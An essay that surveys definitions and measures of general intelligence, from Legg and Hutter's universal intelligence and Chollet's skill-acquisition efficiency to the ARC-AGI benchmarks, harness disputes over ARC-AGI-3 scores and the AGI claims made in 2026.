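*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects to the bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but according to the paper, an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the simpler ones. An agent would therefore get very little credit for being able to run a hospital.

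### A score nobody can calculate

Even after we choose a machine, nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can work out *K* in every case. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some task, we have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of these may still be running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". Roughly, a computer could get closer and closer to the score, but we could never tell how close it was. They built a prototype test that estimates the score.

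José Hernández-Orallo had already developed a simpler test, the C-Test. It uses a version of complexity that also counts a program's running time and that a computer can calculate. One question asks for the next letter after a, d, g, j. The answer is m, and the pattern has a complexity of 9. A harder question, with a complexity of 12, gives a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two sequences alternate, one moving forwards two letters at a time and the other moving backwards. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had led to a usable test, but they complained that the C-Test measures only prediction, while an agent in the real world also has to act.

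### No free lunch

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor, which favours some kinds of problem over others. However, if all possible problems count equally, no learning method does better on average than any other. This result comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, the best-known version of which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

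The network that grokked clock arithmetic with 113 numbers succeeded only because the real addition table follows a rule. If every possible way of filling in the unseen part of the table were equally likely, each of the 113 possible answers to an unseen sum would appear in the same number of tables. The circle method would then be right one time in 113 on average, the same as random guessing.

The theorem's main assumption is that every problem counts equally. Nearly all the tables in that average have no pattern, and we rarely care about problems like that, so some learning methods can still be better than others in practice, and broad learning ability may still be possible. But the theorem does show that a learner has to assume something about which problems are likely. Legg and Hutter make such an assumption when they favour simple environments. Anyone who rejects it needs another way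 of weighting problems, because with equal weights a measure of learning ability would give every learner the same score.

### Are people generally intelligent?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence.

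Goldfeder and colleagues think that people are not generally intelligent either. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning, and we seem general to ourselves only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but computers beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. They conclude that a definition of AGI based on human abilities contradicts itself. A definition that covers every computable task avoids the contradiction, but they say that no machine with finite resources could meet it.

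Before the paper came out, LeCun had argued publicly that human intelligence is not general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in all computable environments. Hassabis claimed only that the brain is general in the sense that, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer), it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Whatever a brain could do with unlimited resources, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

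Hassabis is right that these are different ideas, but his kind of generality is too easy to achieve. With unlimited time, a program that blindly tries one solution after another could also solve a huge range of problems, and Legg and Hutter remark that this might not take much intelligence. People are impressive because they can learn so much in one lifetime, so LeCun's side is right to take the limits into account.

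Their own argument from those limits is weaker than it looks, though. Carlsen's losses show a limit on how well people play chess, not on how many kinds of task they can learn. It also doesn't matter much that we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, since most of them are like the patternless tables in the no-free-lunch average. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a finite amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each, but this is true only if the tasks have nothing in common. A pupil who learns to carry can add infinitely many pairs of numbers without studying each pair. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, although it can do harm when the tasks compete.

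They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite machine could be very good at so many tasks. But Υ is a scale, so one agent can score higher than another without being good at everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They say their definition is closest to François Chollet's, which is about how efficiently a system learns.

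This is a very broad goal for a paper that favours specialisation. Most people would call a machine general if it could learn to outdo us at surgery, law and plumbing, even if it couldn't do any of them yet. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't define "useful", though they criticise some other definitions as impossible to assess. Measuring how fast a system learns doesn't avoid this problem. If one system learns chess faster and another learns cooking faster, we need to know how much each task counts before we can say which is more adaptable, as we did with A and B.

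If we stop using the word "general", as Chalmers would suggest, a real disagreement remains about whether one broad system or many specialists will do better at the tasks we care about. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists, and say that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, with great success. In mathematics, the evidence points somewhat the other way. Language models did better at the 2025 Olympiad than AlphaProof, a system built for proofs, did a year earlier, though the problems were different. Goldfeder and colleagues might reply that a broad model can succeed by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. This may well be true, but if a broad model's success counts as evidence for specialisation, it is hard to imagine what evidence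 could count against it.

### General at which tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until you specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar then counts the system as AGI if it meets nine conditions. For example, it must succeed at most of the tasks, and practice on some must help it with new ones, which excludes a mere collection of unrelated skills.

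Majumdar proves that the same system can count as AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and treats each as a mix on its own. If the pass mark is between the two scores, the system passes under one mix and fails under the other. A single task can't test generality, so the proof is less impressive than the theorem sounds.

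The conclusion still seems right, because more reasonable mixes of environments can also change which agent scores higher. If A and B meet their three environments equally often, B outscores A, 0.73 to 0.43. If the first environment comes up 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, A outscores B, 0.76 to 0.57. The reference-machine problem is a version of this problem, since the choice of machine determines how much each environment counts.

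Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI. If the system fails at any task, you can make that task more common until the system fails too often. But the theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail 5 per cent of the time, and a system fails 1 per cent of the time. You could replace up to 4 per cent of the mix with tasks it always fails, and it would still pass. A very small change could disqualify only a system that is already close to the 5 per cent limit.

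When people call a system general, they usually have in mind the tasks that people do, in roughly the proportions people do them. No theorem singles out this mix, but it is a reasonable choice if we want to know how a machine will affect human life.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do in their verbal definition, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they deny that it can be measured on a single scale, because they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight the enormous number of possible goals and environments. One model might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, and an equally plausible model a very different score.

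We might try to rank agents without weights, by calling one better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This method can't rank A and B, because each does better than the other somewhere. Leike and Hutter proved that it can't rank any agent above another if we include all computable environments, because whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. The method sometimes works with a shorter list of tasks. People rank above dogs if the list is chess, mathematics and military strategy, but neither ranks above the other if we add following a scent.

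A single number can still be useful if different abilities tend to go together. Legg and Hutter say that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing in people and predict how well someone will do academically. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that we can apply this to machines. Language models can do better than the average person on an IQ test without having the other abilities we would expect in a person with that score. We need experiments to find out whether the abilities of AI systems go together, and the answer may differ between kinds of system.

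Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours and strange to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that we find easy. It may also combine brilliant insights with odd mistakes in the same subject. Researchers often call this uneven profile jagged ability.

Image-recognition networks can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who have taken the errors as proof that the networks never grasped what they were labelling. People also fall for optical illusions, but we don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

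Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think that neither one bizarre mistake nor one excellent test score shows whether a system has general intelligence. This seems right, but a failure is still evidence about the task the system failed at, and a system that keeps failing at many different kinds of task probably has narrow abilities.

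## Is intelligence what a system can do, or how efficiently it learns?

You can assume that someone who plays chess very well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. You can't assume this about a chess program. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that AI researchers kept forgetting this difference and so treated a machine's skill at a task as a measure of its intelligence.

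### How to buy skill

Chollet, then at Google, says that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. In his simplest example, a program stores a vast number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. It finds the stored situation most like the current one and copies the move. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. Adding more would make it a better player, but no better at learning a different game.

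OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet defends people who stopped calling chess programs intelligent once the programs worked. He thinks the intelligence was in the researchers, and the programs are only what they produced. This is a better reason than the one Minsky and Turing complained about, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone understands how a program works.

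### Skill divided by what it cost

For Chollet, intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Leaving out some details, each task adds this much to a system's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has when it starts.
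- Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning, as long as that information is still new to it.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest solution for the training cases has to change before it works on new cases.

Suppose a learner sees two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above 0", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A learner that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly. If the shortest rule had worked on every new number, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to any learner's score.

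Now suppose a course has 100 steps. A fast learner picks up everything it needs in the first ten, while a slow learner needs all 100. Chollet counts only ten steps of experience for the fast learner, since the rest told it nothing new. The slow learner has to count all 100. This table uses made-up numbers for three learners who end up equally skilled:

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
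|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Head start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fast learner scores five times as high as the slow one. The learner with a head start needed the least experience, but it scores no better than the slow one because it began with most of the solution and so had little left to work out.

The full score is an average over a scope of tasks, with more weight on the tasks we value. Chollet chooses the tasks people do, and rejects the single scale for every possible agent that universal intelligence proposes. He offers a definition that researchers can use, and doesn't claim it is the one true definition.

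Nobody can calculate the score exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. In practice, Chollet advises comparing systems with similar priors, on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, to see which needs the least experience to reach the same skill.

### From puzzles to games

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) was his first attempt at such a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the second the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. Without being told the rule, the test-taker gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every square correct.

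Solving the puzzle takes some idea of what an object is and what happens when objects collide. Chollet tried to make ARC require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles use no words, and each has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but required more reasoning steps, and the average time people took rose from about 30 seconds to about 300.

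The third version is a set of 135 small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. When Chollet listed ARC's weaknesses in 2019, he had already suggested that a better test would let the test-taker try things out and would measure how much feedback it needed.

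The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent, and one that takes 50 gets 4 per cent. The organisers stop the run at about 50 actions. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Only moves in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

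The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so an average person who sat the whole test would probably score well below 100 per cent. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players, and the best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent. The April revision uses a player just above the middle of those who finished the level, which raised the best launch score to 0.50 per cent.

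### Six years, then sixteen months, then six

In 2020 the winner of the first competition on the original ARC solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search. The best competition score in 2024 was 53.5 per cent. That December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 fell faster. The best models went from about 3 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 took about six months:

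| Date | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, minimal | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, minimal | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official, minimal | 30.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

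A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* was calling the latest frontier model by early December. It has almost no room to improve on the last row, so any further progress would have to appear on the standard harness.

These scores may partly reflect training on similar puzzles rather than efficient learning. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes that training on huge numbers of such puzzles has inflated scores on the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers, without being told which colours they stood for or that the puzzles came from ARC. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code.

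A similar worry applies to Opus 5, because Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. ARC Prize attributed its lead to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on that genre of game. This is the pattern Chollet's argument would lead us to look for, but the evidence comes from a single private test and doesn't show what Anthropic trained on.

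### Whose memory is it?

A language model has no record of its last move unless software supplies one. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it writes in its visible reply, but it loses its private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer offers. For Astra, it keeps private reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the record gets too long.

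Suppose you did a long calculation on many sheets of paper and, each time you turned the page, forgot everything except a short note. You might still reach the answer, but you would waste a lot of effort working out what you had been doing.

This seems to be roughly what happened to Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at different reasoning efforts, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. At maximum effort it scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter it scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort at "none". Oddly, on the standard harness it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2 per cent) than with low effort (17.5 per cent). Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness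 keeps.

TNW also admits that, like many others, it compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models used different harnesses. On the same kind of harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

OpenAI had complained about the official set-up in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from OpenAI, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. The score of 38.3 per cent comes from this test. It may not be comparable with the official 7.8 per cent, since it is nearly five times as high and OpenAI's title refers to a tripling. Outside researchers can generally run only the 25 public games, according to *Schema* (2026), and those are easier.

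The foundation originally said in *ARC-AGI-3* that the official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. It had seen Opus 4.6 go from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game, but stay at 0 on another, with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games.

In reply to OpenAI, Chollet said he considers it fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as accepting "a potential parity issue" between companies as long as they report settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

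I think Chollet's 2019 definition settles most of this question. It treats a stored state and the procedure for updating it as parts of an intelligent system, which means memory is included whether it sits in the model or in the software next to it. If a person writes knowledge of the games into the harness, that knowledge counts as priors. The Duke result looks like skill supplied by such priors, since it didn't carry over to another game. The adapter contains no strategy for any game, and it worked on games that weren't public. The 99.9 per cent is therefore a fair score for Astra and its software together, while 62.7 per cent is the better number for comparing Astra with a rival on equal terms.

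### Did ARC Prize move the goalposts?

Astra surpassed people on ARC Prize's measure of action efficiency. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It added that it had said at launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

That phrase does not appear in the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, though ARC Prize may have used it elsewhere. The revision calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target" that needs new versions of the test. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is far more than 135 games could establish. In December 2024, after o3's result, Chollet wrote that passing ARC does not amount to AGI, and that we would know AGI had arrived when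 it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

So ARC Prize had stated the caveat before Astra's success, but its founders had once expected more from the tests than they now claim. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could handle roughly the range of problems that people can, though he called this highly speculative and compared it to Newell's disappointed hopes for chess. ARC Prize also admits that it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, a prediction that Astra proved wrong.

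Chollet's 2024 criterion at least sets a point at which the new versions should stop. But it is very demanding, because a machine with uneven abilities could fail it for a long time on a few odd tasks that hardly matter.

### Pretraining and evolution

As far as anyone knows, Astra had never seen the private games, but it had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for this earlier learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but actions in the game are only part of the experience in Chollet's formula, and counting them doesn't measure priors at all.

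Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together, so it makes little difference which of the two we call pretraining. Deciding how much of it to count is harder. Chollet counts only information relevant to the task, so training on a million recipes would hardly affect a model's score on a maze game, while practice on thousands of similar mazes would lower it. Outsiders don't know how much such practice the leading models have had. In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". By that rule, it is doubtful whether any large language model should have an ARC score.

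One reply is that people have had a kind of pretraining too, because evolution shaped human brains over hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps a fair comparison would compare a model's pretraining with evolution, and the few minutes it spends on a game with the few minutes a person does.

Chollet answers that we inherit very little information from evolution. Our genes can encode only what affects survival and stays true for a very long time, and we share most of our core knowledge with other primates. The human genome contains nothing about video games and would fit in about 750 megabytes.

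This is a good answer, but it measures evolution by what we inherited, not by how many creatures lived and died. If we treat pretraining the same way, we should count the relevant knowledge a model retains rather than the trillions of words it read. That is probably still more than a baby has, but the people who took the test were adults, and many had presumably played video games before.

Chollet also says that we shouldn't correct for inborn learning strategies the way we correct for priors, because these strategies are the intelligence we want to measure. If pretraining has taught a model a better way to learn as well as more facts, it seems inconsistent to count that against the model. Chollet concedes that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective. Much of the dispute over pretraining depends on where to draw that line, which we can't determine from an ARC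 score.

### Why should efficiency matter?

Chollet accepts that if we know exactly which task we want done, performance on that task is the right thing to measure. A patient who needs a correct diagnosis, for example, doesn't care how many scans the system studied first. Efficiency matters when we don't know which tasks will come up, or when there isn't much to learn from. If a new disease has only twenty recorded cases, a system that needs a million won't help with it.

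But a company can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes, whereas every medical student has to learn anatomy from the beginning. For common tasks with plenty of data, even a model that learns slowly may therefore cost very little to train per copy.

Whether a system is more efficient than people can also depend on which resource we count. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but it cost much more per game. Chollet lists computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be included.

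The definition has some strange results if it is taken as the whole meaning of intelligence. An experienced doctor may pick up a new specialty quickly because she already knows so much, yet she would score lower on the formula than a beginner who gets equally far with the same further study. A machine that could already do every human job but could learn nothing more would score close to zero, though most people would find it odd to call it unintelligent. Pei Wang's definition has a similar drawback. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that our everyday idea of intelligence comes down to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself. That seems about right. Someone choosing a machine for a job needs to know what it can do and, if the job is likely to change, how much it would take to teach it the new one.

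## Has general intelligence already arrived?

Several well-known people announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Most meant that machines could now do what people do, and few were talking about how efficiently machines learn. To check such a claim, we need to know which people to compare a machine with, on which tasks, and how well it has to do. The best-known definitions all leave at least one of these unspecified.

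### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a machine has to produce results that somebody would pay for, so doing well on puzzles isn't enough. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that the AI companies' definitions don't specify whether a machine has to match the best person at a task, an average one, or one picked at random. The charter also leaves open whether "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as bricklaying.

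"Most" is ambiguous too, since it could mean most jobs or most pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, chose pay for a similar test. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is a machine, and his threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Suppose 20 people in a town earn 150,000 a year and the other 80 earn 30,000. The 20 earn 56 per cent of all wages, so a machine that could do only their jobs would meet the threshold, even though it couldn't do the other 80 jobs.

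Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. It also changes when machines take over the work. Offices once paid people to do arithmetic all day, and stopped when machines did it for almost nothing. If we update the list of valuable jobs every year, the ones machines have taken over drop off it, much as solved problems used to stop counting as AI. We would need to fix the list in advance. OpenAI's GDPval (2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, is a step towards this, but it covers work done mainly on a computer and tests separate tasks rather than whole jobs.

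For some years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI, because a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes in wording. According to a December 2024 news report, a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI as systems able to earn OpenAI's first investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion, which a company could earn from one very popular narrow product. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI said it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did. On 27 April 2026 they replaced this with payments that run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.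 Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. When OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era" that September, the published terms no longer tied any payment to AGI.

### Percentiles of people

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question of whether an AI system is AGI with a set of levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises them. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most tasks. An "expert" reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The lowest level is "emerging" AGI, where they put the chatbots of the time. They grade generality separately, so AlphaGo is a virtuoso but narrow. They also treat autonomy separately, whereas OpenAI's charter includes it in the definition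 of AGI.

If AGI is divided into levels, people who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may still agree that it is "emerging" AGI. But a system's level depends on which tasks it is tested on and which people it is compared with. The median Welsh speaker is much better at Welsh than the median adult, so a translation program could be competent compared with Welsh speakers and superhuman compared with adults in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, which leaves both largely to DeepMind.

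*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by DeepMind researchers in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The researchers propose giving private tests of each faculty to a system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The results would form a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. This is a behavioural definition because it considers only what a system can do, not how it does it.

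Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would count as AGI. They say a system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Most people would not meet even the lower standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it can't be more than half.

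They also have to decide what counts as part of the system. They want to test a model together with its built-in tools, which raises the same problem as the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. If a memory test includes questions about historical events and the system looks up the answers online, the test measures how well it searches. At a minimum, they require that people taking the test get the same tools.

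So far they have published profiles only of imaginary systems. They say good tests are particularly lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. DeepMind announced a public contest to create them, as Burnell and Kelly (2026) explain in a post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) published scores for real systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by analysing which test results go together in people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system counts as an AGI if it scores all 100.

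| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. An employee with the same abilities could solve equations but wouldn't remember their colleagues from one day to the next.

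Equal weights imply that speed matters as much as reasoning, and that a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. A system that couldn't store new memories could still score 90 per cent. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that a weakness in one essential ability can hold back everything else. He uses a family of averages, starting with the ordinary one, that increasingly penalise uneven scores. He gives GPT-5's score as 58 per cent on the ordinary average, 16 per cent on the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) and roughly zero on the harmonic mean. His combined measure over the whole range gives 24 per cent.

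Those lower figures are less reliable than they seem because they depend on how Fourati handles zeros. The geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny number. If he had treated GPT-5's memory score as 1 per cent instead, its geometric mean would have been about 39 per cent and its combined score about 36 per cent. No memory test is accurate enough to determine which number to use. His objection also applies only to partial scores. A system needs full marks in every ability to score 100, so the weights affect how close it seems to be to AGI but not whether it has got there.

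It is unclear whether people would meet this standard. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues chose skills that educated people frequently have, but a person can lack several of them and still be well educated.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues also dropped six of the sixteen broad abilities in one standard list, including touch, smell and physical coordination. They say they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They add that their score doesn't predict how much work a system could automate, so a system could score 100 and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

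### "Most" and "all"

Google DeepMind has used both "most" and "all" in defining AGI. Fletcher and Khan quote a 2025 definition from the company as AI at least as capable as people at "most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, usually requires all the cognitive abilities that people have. The difference is large, because a machine that could do everything except remember the previous day would meet the first definition but not the second.

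It is unclear whose abilities "all" covers, since nobody can do physics like Einstein and also compose like Mozart. Hassabis seems to include both, since he has suggested a test that hardly any physicist could have passed. It would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. On the company's podcast in December 2025, he described minimal AGI as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task we would expect of people in general. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including its most extraordinary achievements. This distinction avoids a good deal of confusion, although the definition of minimal AGI does not list the tasks an agent must be able to do.

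### The claims of 2026

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* is the earliest of these claims and the most careful. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, published it as a comment in *Nature* in February. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They argue that a system need not be perfect or skilled at every task, since we don't demand that of people, and that it need not think like a human. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" we already have generally intelligent artificial systems (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and they think Turing would have agreed.

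Their best point is that critics often unfairly compare a language model with an imaginary person who has every human skill, a standard no real person would meet. But readers have to decide for themselves what counts as "reasonable standards", so someone who thinks that learning on the job is essential to general intelligence can accept all their evidence and still disagree.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, accepts that current systems do many clever things and aren't confined to one kind of problem, but objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The difference matters because people expect much more of AGI, such as the autonomy in OpenAI's charter. Evidence that a chatbot has broad abilities doesn't show that it could hold down a job.

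Another objection is that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, even though we built the models and know that they predict text. But knowing how engineers trained a network isn't enough to know what it learned. The networks that learned to add by rotating around a circle were trained in the ordinary way, and researchers discovered their method only by examining their internals.

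In March Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An agent could meet this definition with one lucky success, which is weak evidence of broad ability in a person or a machine.

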